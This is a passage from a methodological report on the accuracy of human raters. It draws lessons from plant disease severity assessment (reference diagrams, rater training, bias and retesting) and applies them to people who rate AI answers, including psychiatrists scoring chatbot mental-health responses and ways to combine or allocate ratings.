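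They tested both sets on 37 people with no experience of rating disease. Each person first rated 50 leaflets unaided, with 30 seconds per image. After a 15-minute break, everyone rated the same images in a different order, with 19 people randomly assigned to use the old diagrams and 18 the new ones. The new set raised average concordance from 0.82 to 0.96. The old set made no significant difference (0.83 compared with 0.80). About a third of the raters who had done well unaided got worse with the old set, by up to 0.15.

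Franceschi and colleagues also fitted equations for the average error and for the spread between raters. For leaflets with 10 and 60 percent disease, these equations give (in percentage points):

| Aid | Average error at 10% | Spread at 10% | Average error at 60% | Spread at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.1 | 5.2 | +7.2 | 19.2 |
| Old diagrams | −2.2 | 5.4 | −8.1 | 12.6 |
| New diagrams | +1.0 | 2.9 | −0.8 | 6.1 |

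On heavily diseased leaflets, the old diagrams brought the raters' estimates closer together but moved their average from seven points too high to eight points too low. Someone who looked only at the spread of the estimates would have concluded that the diagrams worked.

The published precision figures need correcting. For the old diagrams, the study reports a precision of 0.77 and a concordance of 0.83, but concordance cannot exceed precision. The reported precision equals the concordance multiplied by Cb, the same mistake as in the online teaching text on reliability. Dividing the concordance by Cb instead gives 0.90. The fitted line also gives 0.90, because precision should equal its slope (0.88) divided by the scale shift (0.98). The concordance figures therefore look sound, but the old diagrams did not leave raters as imprecise as the study concludes.

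In the researchers' simulated fungicide trials, the new diagrams halved the number of leaflets raters needed to assess. Detecting a five-point difference between two products with 80% probability required 40 leaflets per plot with the old diagrams or no diagrams, 20 with the new ones, and 10 with perfect measurement.

It is hard to say what made the new set better, because colour, spacing and the number of pictures all changed at once. In the rice study, colour and black-and-white sets did about equally well, as did linear and logarithmic spacing, but those diagrams went only up to 36 percent. A plausible cause of the improvement is that the old soybean set had just three pictures between 18 and 78.5 percent, the range where its raters made their largest errors.

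The number of diagrams in a reference set may matter less than which severities they show. Bock, Hotchkiss and Wood (2016), in *Assessing disease severity*, gave 12 raters sets of three, five, seven or ten diagrams of pecan scab. For the least accurate estimates, three diagrams reduced the error as much as ten, but only when raters estimated a percentage. When they had to choose the closest diagram instead, only the ten-diagram set matched the accuracy of percentage estimates made with diagrams. The study used only 20 images, so it can't rule out modest differences between the sets.

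### Online training, diagrams, or both

Few studies compare the aids with one another. The most direct comparison comes from Cazon, Paredes and colleagues, in *Optimizing visual estimation of peanut late leaf spot severity*, published in 2025. They tested TraineR2, a new set of diagrams, and the two together:

| Aid | Concordance before | Concordance after | ICC with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online training | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
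| Diagrams | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Both | – | 0.97 | 0.95 |

(The precision figures published with these have the same fault as in the soybean study, since they are lower than the concordance. The two columns could also have been swapped, in which case all the concordance values would be a little lower, but the order of the three aids would not change.)

Training raised scores by 0.09 and diagrams raised them by 0.07. Cazon and colleagues describe the gains from training as slightly smaller than those from diagrams, which is true of the final scores but not of the improvement. However, the training test started from a lower baseline, which left more room to improve. Training closed half of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score, while diagrams closed about 64% of theirs. Because the starting points differed, neither calculation shows which aid is better.

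Once raters had diagrams, adding training made no significant difference to their accuracy, though their agreement was slightly higher. A team that already uses good diagrams may gain little from an online course. Raters can also look at diagrams while they work, whereas they have to remember what they learned in training. Training would matter more where raters can't consult diagrams while working or don't yet know how to use them.

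### How much of the gain comes from the aid

In 78 of the 105 studies that Del Ponte and colleagues reviewed, the same people rated specimens first unaided and then with diagrams. By the second round they were used to the task and had seen the range of severities, so some of the improvement in that round may be due to practice. Another 18 studies had no unaided round, so they could not measure improvement.

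In the soybean study, raters with the old diagrams had the same practice as the others and hardly improved, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the 0.14 gained with the new set. However, the old diagrams could have cancelled out a real benefit of practice. Experienced loquat raters rated the same images three times without improving significantly, which also suggests that repetition does little by itself. A group that rated twice without any aid would measure the effect of practice directly. Del Ponte and colleagues recommend repeating the test after one or two weeks, both with and without the diagrams, to see how much practice and experience contribute.

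Several studies report that diagrams help the worst raters most. Some of this would happen whatever the diagrams did, because a rater whose first score was low partly through bad luck will tend to do better the second time, and a rater who starts at 0.95 has almost no room to improve. But with one set of diagrams, a third of the good raters got worse. If luck were the cause, good raters' scores would also have fallen with the other, newer set, and with that set the group as a whole ended near the maximum.

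Most of the people tested were novices. The reviewed studies reported the experience of 650 raters who worked both with and without diagrams, and 513 of them had no experience. Only three studies used experienced raters exclusively. The large average gains are therefore mostly evidence about beginners, and the loquat result is a reason not to expect gains as large for experts.

Nearly all the tests also used images on a screen or page. Bock and colleagues expect accuracy to be a little lower in real assessments. Even small changes in the material can affect ratings. When Hilton and colleagues' raters used diagrams, their concordance was 0.86 on small pecan leaflets and 0.82 on large ones. Accuracy also differed between raters at different locations, both with and without the diagrams.

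### Training people who rate AI output

Fewer studies have tested training for raters of AI output, and they rarely have a known correct answer to check ratings against. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, a 2021 paper by Elizabeth Clark and colleagues, is an exception. The researchers asked members of the public whether a person or GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, had written a story, news article or recipe. Untrained people did no better than guessing. The researchers then tested training with detailed instructions, annotated examples, and human and machine texts shown side by side. Accuracy rose to 55% at best, and the improvement was not significant across the three kinds of text.

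These methods did little, although they resemble the ones that worked on leaves. Training helps raters assess diseased leaves because it teaches them to read information that the leaf contains. A fluent text may contain no reliable sign of who wrote it, which would leave little for training to teach. Before paying for rater training, a developer could check whether anyone, given plenty of time, can get the test items right.

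More often, developers measure training by how often raters agree with them. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, a 2020 OpenAI study, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained raters to compare summaries and gave them continuing feedback. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The raters had evidently learned to judge about as the researchers did, but we can't tell from these figures whether the researchers were right.

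*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, published in 2025 by Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, aims to make people's choices conform to the rule that a learning algorithm assumes they follow. Any algorithm that learns from choices has to assume some such rule, as the Bradley-Terry formula does. When comparing two clips of an agent's behaviour, people might prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward, or the one in which its decisions are closer to the best available. An agent that starts in a bad position and acts perfectly does badly by the first rule but well by the second.

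In three experiments, the researchers showed people the quantities that such a rule uses, trained them to follow a particular rule, or reworded the question. Each intervention brought people's choices significantly closer to the intended rule. The researchers wanted to change only how people express what they value. This can make the learned reward more accurate, because an algorithm draws wrong conclusions when people choose by a different rule from the one it assumes. Telling leaf raters whether to count yellow tissue as diseased is a similar intervention. But the same kind of training can steer people towards either rule, so the fact that they follow a rule after training doesn't show that the developer picked the better one.

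### When training only imposes the trainer's view

Training improves accuracy when the feedback comes from something more reliable than the raters, such as a leaf whose diseased area has been measured or an error inserted on purpose. When the feedback is the trainer's opinion, raters may learn the trainer's knowledge, mistakes, or both. The only way to tell is to test the raters against answers that did not come from the trainer.

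Copying a good trainer can make a panel less accurate. Suppose five raters are each right on 75% of comparisons and their mistakes are unrelated. Their majority vote is right on about 90%, because it is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong at once. If they all learn to answer exactly as a trainer who is right on 85% would, each rater improves by ten points, but the majority vote falls to 85% because they now all make the same mistakes. Real raters already share some errors, so a real panel would have less to lose, but perfect agreement after training should still make a developer suspicious.

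Some instructions properly impose a view. A company may decide that its medical chatbot should always mention when to see a doctor, and raters need to know that rule whether or not they agree with it. Keeping such rules separate from claims of fact in the guidelines would help distinguish departures from policy from factual errors, such as missing a wrong dose. Calibration doesn't always produce agreement. The three psychiatrists in the mental health study disagreed even after a 90-minute calibration session.

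### Preparing raters of AI answers

What follows about AI feedback is inferred from the plant disease findings, and nobody has tested most of it on people who rate AI answers.

A developer should give raters a qualifying test before relying on their credentials. The test needs items whose correct ratings are known, such as pairs of answers in which one contains a planted error, and these items should be separate from those used for practice. They should also be chosen so that raters can't score well by habit. Someone who always picks the longer answer scores 80% if the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, but only 50% if it is better in half of them. Short tests are also imprecise. A rater who gets 40 of 50 items right may have a long-run success rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%, so it makes little sense to accept someone at 82% and reject someone at 78%.

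Candidates who fail deserve instruction and a second test before the developer rejects them, because the novices in Bardsley and Ngugi's study improved a lot after an explanation of the symptoms. Bock and colleagues advise replacing only raters who remain very inaccurate.

Anchor examples, which are sample answers with an agreed score, are the nearest equivalent to standard area diagrams. The rice and pecan results suggest that they would mainly correct scores that are too high or too low overall, and would do less to help raters tell a better answer from a worse one. They should therefore matter most for ratings from 1 to 5 and for rubric criteria. When a rater chooses between two answers, a general tendency to score high or low applies to both and cancels out.

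Researchers measure the disease severity shown in a standard area diagram, but the scores attached to example answers for AI raters are usually someone's opinion. For factual accuracy, a developer can make more objective examples by adding one, three or six errors to a correct answer. For tone or helpfulness, the scores will reflect the developer's view, and the developer should say so in the guidelines.

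The gap in the old soybean diagrams suggests that reference examples should cover the range where most ratings fall. If nearly all of a capable model's answers deserve a 4 or a 5, a set with one excellent, one mediocre and one terrible example doesn't help raters choose between those two scores. Several examples of both a 4 and a 5 would be more useful. They should also differ in length and style, because raters who see only long examples of a 5 may come to associate length with a high score.

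New anchors need a trial like the soybean one. The developer would have everyone rate a set of items with known scores, then give the anchors to a randomly chosen half of the raters and have everyone rate the items again. Any improvement in the group without anchors shows how much comes from practice. The developer should look at individual raters as well as averages, since the raters who got worse with the old diagrams had been good without them.

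Warning raters about known errors takes little effort, but raters can overcorrect. Someone told to beware of long answers may start marking down answers that are long for good reason. After such a warning, a developer could repeat the test with padded answers and add pairs in which the longer answer contains something the user needs. The warning has worked if raters stop preferring the padded answers without starting to reject the useful long ones.

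The benefits of training may fade, so the developer should keep testing raters by mixing items with known answers into their ordinary work. With ten such items a week, a rater whose success rate had fallen from 85% to 70% would get about 28 of 40 right in a month instead of the expected 34, a shortfall that would seldom occur by chance. A fall of five points would mean only two fewer correct answers and would go unnoticed. Recording the time spent on each item would also show whether a rater makes more mistakes when working fast. If so, paying by the hour instead of by the item might improve accuracy more than another round of training.

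## Telling rater error from a real difference of expert view

The three psychiatrists in the mental health study rated the same AI responses very differently, despite a shared rubric and a calibration session. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held different, equally principled views of good care. If so, more training would be pointless, and averaging the ratings would discard what the experts know. But low agreement can also result from a vague rubric, missing information or inconsistent rating, and each needs a different remedy.

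### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. The messages tested for ten kinds of harm, such as supporting suicidal thoughts or going along with a delusion. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered every message. The psychiatrists, who had 4 to 13 years of clinical experience, first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed. They then scored all 360 responses on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model wrote each one.

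| Factor | ICC | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
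| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Even the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings would have a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the factor.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses concerning hallucinations, suicidal thoughts, self-harm and delusions, where the average deviation between raters was 0.56 to 0.60 points, and least about ADHD, where it was 0.46. Jafari and colleagues call this a paradox because safety rules are clearer for suicide than for ADHD. The difference between those two topics is probably real (the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.26 points). But the psychiatrists disagreed about three quarters as much on ADHD as on suicide, so most of the disagreement has little to do with high stakes.

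In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Rater A first asked whether a response could hurt someone and generally passed those that could not. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and saw a safe but cold reply as a failure. Rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which the AI has no access to, and wanted replies to state the AI's limits plainly.

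The researchers use this to argue against averaging. If A gives a response 4 and C gives it 2, each for a considered reason, the average of 3 reflects neither rater's standard. A model trained on such averages learns a compromise that nobody chose, so averaging is a policy decision even though it looks like arithmetic. They also doubt that the psychiatrists could have reached a correct rating through discussion. Longer discussion might only make them conform, one of them would have to give up a defensible clinical position, and there may be no correct answer to find. As Rater B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their outlook before they rate, and keeping ratings from different outlooks separate.

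### The same ratings read as leaf ratings

A plant pathologist would first check for constant bias. On boundaries, the factor with the lowest reliability, Rater C scored 332 of the 360 responses as 2 and averaged about 1.5 points below the other raters. That offset lowers the study's ICC, which measures absolute agreement.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this offset matters. The variance between the three raters' averages is 0.82. If w is the average variance of a single rater's scores, then

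consistency = 0.087 × (w + 0.82) / w

The variances for A and C follow approximately from the published counts and averages. B's variance is a guess, but w is probably between 0.35 and 0.5, which puts consistency between 0.23 and 0.29. Ignoring the offset therefore roughly triples the figure, to about the level of the best factors, but leaves it well below 0.40. C's narrow range lowers consistency through the effect described earlier for leaves of similar severity. C gave a score other than 2 only 28 times, which leaves very little variation for the other raters' scores to match.

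Some of the evidence for a deeper conflict is weaker than it looks. C gave a 2 for boundaries to 163 of the 170 responses (96%) that A gave a 4. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, so we would expect about 157 even if C's scores were unrelated to A's.

Krippendorff's alpha can be negative just because one rater consistently scores higher than another. Alpha compares how much ratings of the same response differ with how much ratings drawn at random from the whole pool differ. If one rater always gives 2 and another always gives 4, their ratings of the same response always differ, while two random ratings differ only about half the time, so alpha is close to −1 although neither rater responds to quality. Jafari and colleagues also report an alpha of −0.20 for boundaries and infer that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. However, the ICC for the same factor is slightly positive,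 which means that the psychiatrists' scores had a weak tendency to rise together.

In the interview, Rater C explained that the low scores went to responses that didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not from a professional. Very few did. Rater A was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The researchers describe this as an irreducible conflict of values, but the rubric is partly responsible for the disagreement. It requires a "clear role statement" for a 4, which is close to C's rule, so arguably A was the one who departed from the rubric. A 2 is for responses that both lack a disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment plans, so a response that lacks a disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description. C seems to have scored such responses low because the disclaimer was missing, and A seems to have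 scored them higher because they didn't overstep.

Clearer instructions would help, as they would with leaf raters who disagree about yellowed tissue. The developer could replace the factor with separate questions about whether the response states that it comes from an AI, whether it diagnoses or prescribes, and whether it recommends professional care where the user needs it. Almost anyone could answer the first question, and the psychiatrists' ratings would very likely become more consistent.

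They would still disagree about whether a response without the reminder deserves a lower mark. The reminder may keep one user from relying too heavily on a chatbot and drive away another who has no other source of help. So Jafari and colleagues are right that a value judgement remains, but a developer can make it once and openly, rather than leaving each rater to make it privately under a vague rubric.

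The researchers also misread Rater C's scores on the two harm factors. C's scores were the highest, which they take to mean that C saw the most potential for harm. But on their rubric a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm", so C saw the least. C was strict about empathy and boundaries but lenient about harm. That may well be a coherent position, and no single correction for strictness would fit all of C's ratings.

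Only one of the three raters represents each outlook, so we can't distinguish the influence of a school of psychiatry from an individual's habits. Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once, as the researchers acknowledge, so we don't know how many of these ratings they would repeat. The interviews can't tell us either, because people can give a sensible reason for a judgement they wouldn't make again. C's explanation of the boundaries scores is more convincing than most because it is specific and fits hundreds of ratings.

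### Why agreement alone cannot decide

Suppose raters choose between two AI answers, and any two raters agree on 70% of pairs. One possible explanation is that every pair contains a better answer and each rater finds it 82% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to anyone else's. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.82² + 0.18² = 0.70

Another possibility is that nobody makes a mistake. Every pair consists of a concise answer and a detailed one, 82% of raters prefer concise answers, and 18% prefer detailed ones. Two raters picked at random agree when they share a preference, which again happens 0.82² + 0.18² = 70% of the time. Asking more people about each pair would not distinguish error from a difference in preference, because the votes would split about 82 to 18 in both cases.

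Retesting helps tell error from a real difference of view. If the same raters judge the same pairs again some weeks later, the error-prone raters make new mistakes and match their earlier choices only 70% of the time, while members of the two camps match theirs 100% of the time.

Real panels are likely to contain both slips and settled differences. If every rater has a settled view of each pair but slips at random, equally often on all pairs, then

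2v − 1 = (2a − 1) / (2s − 1)

where a is the agreement between raters, s is the agreement of raters with themselves, and v is the agreement there would be without slips. When a is 70% and s is 85%, v is 79%. Removing the slips would then reduce disagreement from 30% to 21%, and the remaining 21% would come from settled views. When a and s are both 70%, v is 100%, so slips explain everything. Slips are probably more common when two answers are close in quality, so the formula gives only an approximation.

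A settled view can also be wrong, as the majority was on soybean leaf 14. A doctor who learned an outdated dose will approve it every time, so when a question has a factual answer, even consistent raters need checking.

### What retests have found

People do not agree with themselves 100% of the time, even when judging their own preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two AI answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called that answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Differences of view between raters cannot explain these changes, because each person was compared only with themselves. The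 sample is small, so the long-run figure could be from about 57% to 79%, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Even so, a developer who finds 70% agreement between raters has no grounds to assume that each rater would agree with themselves much more often.

Experts also disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a 2017 study by S. L. Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline abnormality, they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), expert annotators twice tagged the errors in 90 AI-written descriptions of video clips. For the most frequent error types in Italian, the kappa for self-agreement ranged from 0.19 for "missing name" to 0.66,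 with "wrong action" at 0.26. A difference of philosophy can hardly explain why someone tags a missing name on one occasion and not the other. With 24 types of error to look for, they more likely overlooked it.

Other raters do seem to have stable standards of their own. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses from 1 to 5. They agreed only modestly, with an alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. When they rerated some pairs after a delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. One point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they are consistent with each annotator having a stable idea of what "similar" means.

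In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other but only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. Fixed differences of view would not produce this pattern. Annotators' scores had been only weakly related in the first round, so the two had evidently moved towards a common understanding of the task. Some improvement in agreement was to be expected anyway, because the set included texts on which the first scores were more than 50 points apart, and gaps that large tend to shrink on a second attempt.

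### Disagreement as noise or as information

Researchers who work on human feedback disagree about how much of this variation is worth keeping. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that most of it reflects people's tastes. They examined two large collections of human preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters clearly diverged on 39% and 24% of pairs. After reading samples of these pairs, they sorted the causes into ten types. The most common were:

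| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Raters could disagree about a single pair of responses for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models predicted about as strong a preference when raters disagreed about a pair as when they agreed.

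Their percentages are better evidence of what raters could have disagreed about than of why they actually disagreed. The researchers assigned the causes of disagreement themselves and did not test whether the raters would make the same choices again. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so an outsider can usually attribute a disagreement to taste, even if one rater was clicking at random.

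In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile argue for keeping disagreement in medical data too. Their strong perspectivism preserves all the labels during training and evaluation, while the weak version gathers many opinions but may still reduce them to one label. They cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them, and conclude that the majority verdict represented the radiologists poorly. The same figure would arise if every radiologist were wrong on at least a tenth of the images and the majority were almost always right. In that case, the majority diagnosis would serve a patient better than labels that faithfully represented each radiologist.

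The best evidence that good method can remove much disagreement comes from a study on a subject close to the psychiatrists' own. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at varying risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, using a form with 30 specific items. The clinicians trained beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.21 at best in the psychiatrists' study. Under the rubric, failing to remind users that they are talking to an AI is a fault but not a dangerous one, which settles in advance the question that divided Raters A and C. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the benchmark behind the study, says that narrower questions and a set order for answering them helped clinicians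 and automated judges agree.

Bentley and colleagues did not vary the rubric, the training and the feedback separately, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the benchmark, and may have shared its habits. The conversations also ranged from no risk to immediate danger, which makes a high alpha easier to reach. About a quarter of the verdicts were still not unanimous. When two clinicians differed, most often one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm", because a single item on the form could decide the whole rating.

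Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, take the middle position that whether disagreement is error depends on the task. If people count how often a name appears in a document, any disagreement is an error. If they classify images, some images are truly ambiguous. If they decide whether a text is sexist, they draw on their own beliefs, and the differences are worth recording. Even then, tired raters and unclear instructions add noise, which Kraus and Kroll would reduce with training, short tasks and pilot studies. But they warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They cite a study that achieved high agreement on violence in television programmes but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

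The dispute is partly about two different questions. The suicide-risk study shows that clinicians can agree on whether a response follows a detailed rubric. The psychiatrists' interviews are about what such a rubric should require, and the six clinicians' agreement on how to apply one doesn't establish that.

### A sequence of tests

When experts disagree, a developer can test the possible causes one at a time. The sequence below is inferred from the studies described here and is not an established protocol.

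| Test | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Retest the same raters on the same items | They contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other | Mostly slips |
| | They repeat themselves but still disagree with each other | Different views, different readings of the rubric, or fixed mistakes |
| Clarify the rule | Agreement rises | Raters had read the instructions differently |
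| Add missing context | Agreement rises | Raters had imagined different situations |
| Ask for reasons | The rater withdraws the rating | An error |
| | The reason depends on a fact | Possibly an error, which someone can check |
| | The reason depends on a priority | A real difference of view |
| Look for stable groups | The same raters side together on new items | A shared outlook, or a shared mistake |
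| | They don't | Individual standards |

Disagreement may have several causes at once, and these can interact. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts the causes into features of the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that an ambiguous text may divide people by background. Agreement is therefore worth measuring again after each step.

Retesting comes first because it can make the other steps unnecessary. The second session should come late enough for raters to have forgotten their answers and should show each pair in reverse order. The rater's answers should vary across the retested items, because someone who gives a 2 to 92% of responses, as Rater C did, would match about 85% of their earlier ratings even by assigning scores at random in those proportions. With 100 repeated choices, a self-agreement of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points, which is small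 enough to distinguish it from 85%.

If there are too many items to repeat them all, reading behaviour may help in choosing which ones to repeat. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two AI responses before choosing between them. Raters who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the responses at least twice, probably because they were undecided. Raters who agreed were more likely to reread in general.

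A clarified rule should be tested in the same way as new anchor examples, by giving it to only a randomly chosen half of the raters, because a second look alone may have helped the Estonian annotators. The developer should also ask whether raters think the rule is right, since people can follow a rule they disagree with. Some studies leave the rule vague on purpose. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked their raters to judge "quality" without defining it, to encourage personal interpretations, so a definition might have removed some of the disagreement they found.

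The evidence for adding context comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark in which 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements about whether AI responses met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user's question lacked information or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, and in 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Physicians evidently found it harder to agree when they had to guess the patient's situation than when the medical question itself was open. Rater B in the psychiatrists' study gave a similar explanation, that each rater imagines a different person receiving the response.

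Better context would probably not remove most of the disagreement, because missing information explained only about 3% of its variation. General harshness hardly mattered either, since differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and removing seven outlying physicians' votes changed the disagreement rate by less than a tenth of a point. In the psychiatrists' boundaries scores, by contrast, one person's offset dominated.

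Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the largest share of the variance, 81.8%, to individual cases and treat it as inconsistent judgement. That figure is too high for inconsistency alone because it includes real differences between good and bad responses. If two physicians disagree on 22% of cases, the variance within a case is 0.22 / 2, or 0.11, which is about 60% of the total variance of 0.18. Nobody can say how much of this disagreement is slips, because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas call for such a retest as their highest priority.

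Added context can also make the ratings unfair. The AI responded without knowing the user's age or whether anyone was at home with them, so a rater who knows these things should judge the response by what the AI could reasonably have done without that information. The best response may have been to ask the user for it.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a practical way to use raters' reasons to tell errors from real disagreement. Annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether the explanations, including their own, supported the labels. The researchers counted a label as an error only if none of the people who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. The same procedure would work for experts rating AI answers, but it is lenient because it misses mistakes that raters still believe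 are right. *EVADE* (2025) has language models write the explanations instead, which is presumably cheaper, but a plausible explanation from a model doesn't show that any rater had it in mind.

To find groups, a developer should check how often particular raters agree with each other, as well as the average. Suppose two equally large camps make opposite choices on 60% of items and the same choice on the rest. Two random raters agree 70% of the time, but raters from the same camp always agree, while raters from different camps agree 40% of the time. If independent errors caused the disagreement, any two raters would agree about 70% of the time. Some raters will side together by chance, so the developer should form the groups using half of the items and test them on the other half. Three raters are too few for this, because two of them will always be closer to each other than to the third.

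*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping disagreement between groups. On synthetic data, the model recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining ratings. With real experts, the developer has to guess which part of their background matters. Raters A and C both trained in child and adolescent psychiatry, so grouping by specialty would have put together the two psychiatrists whose average ratings were furthest apart.

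## Assigning raters and combining their ratings

Developers who know why experts disagree still have to decide who rates which items and how to combine the ratings. Plant pathologists advise using few raters and many leaves. AI developers commonly collect three to five ratings per item and combine them by majority vote or averaging. Each approach suits a different purpose, and neither removes errors that the raters share.

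### Who rates what

Suppose a fungicide reduces rust from 26 percent of the leaf area to 20 percent. One rater, whose estimates are 8 points too high, assesses all the sprayed plots. Another, whose estimates are 2 points too high, assesses all the unsprayed plots. The ratings for both sets of plots average 28 percent, so the fungicide appears to have no effect. If either rater had assessed every plot, the six-point difference would have remained, because a constant bias raises both averages equally.

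Bock and colleagues say raters are probably the biggest source of error in disease assessment. They advise using as few raters as possible in an experiment and assigning them at random if there are several. The analysis can then estimate how high or low each rater tends to score and remove that from the comparison. In a small trial, chance may still give one rater mostly sprayed plots, so it seems safer to have each rater assess a complete set of treatments.

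In a simulation study, Chiang (2015) found that rater bias made researchers miss real differences more often at some disease severities but had little effect on false alarms. Bias can still cause false alarms when different people assess the two treatments. In the example above, a fungicide with no effect would seem to have raised disease by six points.

AI developers run the same risk if one team scores the old model's answers and another scores the new model's. Having one person choose between the two answers avoids that risk. If raters score answers separately, each should get a random mix of models and topics, and the mix should stay the same from week to week in case their standards drift. Raters may also disagree more about some models than others. In the mental health study, the three psychiatrists' scores on the boundaries factor differed from one another by an average of 0.92 points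 for GPT-5's responses and 0.76 for Grok-4's. Jafari and colleagues therefore warn that a reliability figure from one model's answers may not apply to another's.

Bock and colleagues recommend rating at least 30 specimens, citing 2016 simulations by Chiang and colleagues. As a rough illustration, suppose that severity varies between leaves with a standard deviation of 5 points and that the rater's random errors have a standard deviation of 6 points. With 30 leaves per treatment, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5.7 points between treatments. With 10 leaves per treatment, the difference has to be nearly 10 points for the same chance of detection.

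### More items or more raters per item

Having three people rate every leaf may seem more careful, but for a fixed number of ratings it makes the overall average less certain. If L is the variance between leaves and E is the variance of a rater's scatter, the average over N leaves with K ratings each has a variance of

L / N + E / (N × K)

Adding raters per leaf reduces only the part due to scatter, while adding leaves reduces both parts. With the figures above and 300 ratings to spend, the standard error is 0.45 points for 300 leaves rated once, 0.61 for 100 leaves rated three times, and 0.98 for 30 leaves rated ten times. Bias depends on which raters take part, so three raters have the same average bias whether they each assess a different 100 leaves or all assess the same 100.

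This argument applies when the goal is to estimate an average, such as disease severity in a plot or a model's overall score. It does not apply when a breeder is selecting individual plants or a developer wants to know how raters' opinions are split on each answer.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulations to study the trade-off for AI evaluation. They modelled how people's labels varied in five datasets, then generated labels for human raters and two AI models. Model A labelled items just as people did, and model B did the same with some added noise. They looked for the smallest number of human ratings needed to find a statistically significant difference between the models.

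They compared the models with people in several ways. One was to check whether the most common label matched. Another was to compare the full distribution of labels, which distinguishes a comment that six out of ten people call toxic from one that nine out of ten do. With 30% noise, the smallest sufficient budgets among those tested were:

| Data | Majority vote: total ratings | Majority vote: ratings per item | Distribution: total ratings | Distribution: ratings per item |
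|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For majority votes, collecting more ratings per item usually made it harder to distinguish the two models. The extra ratings make model B's majority more stable as well as model A's, which hides the noise, and for a fixed total they leave fewer items to compare. In one illustration with 2,500 ratings, model A scored higher in 86% of runs when each item had one rating, but in only 56% when 100 items had 25 ratings each.

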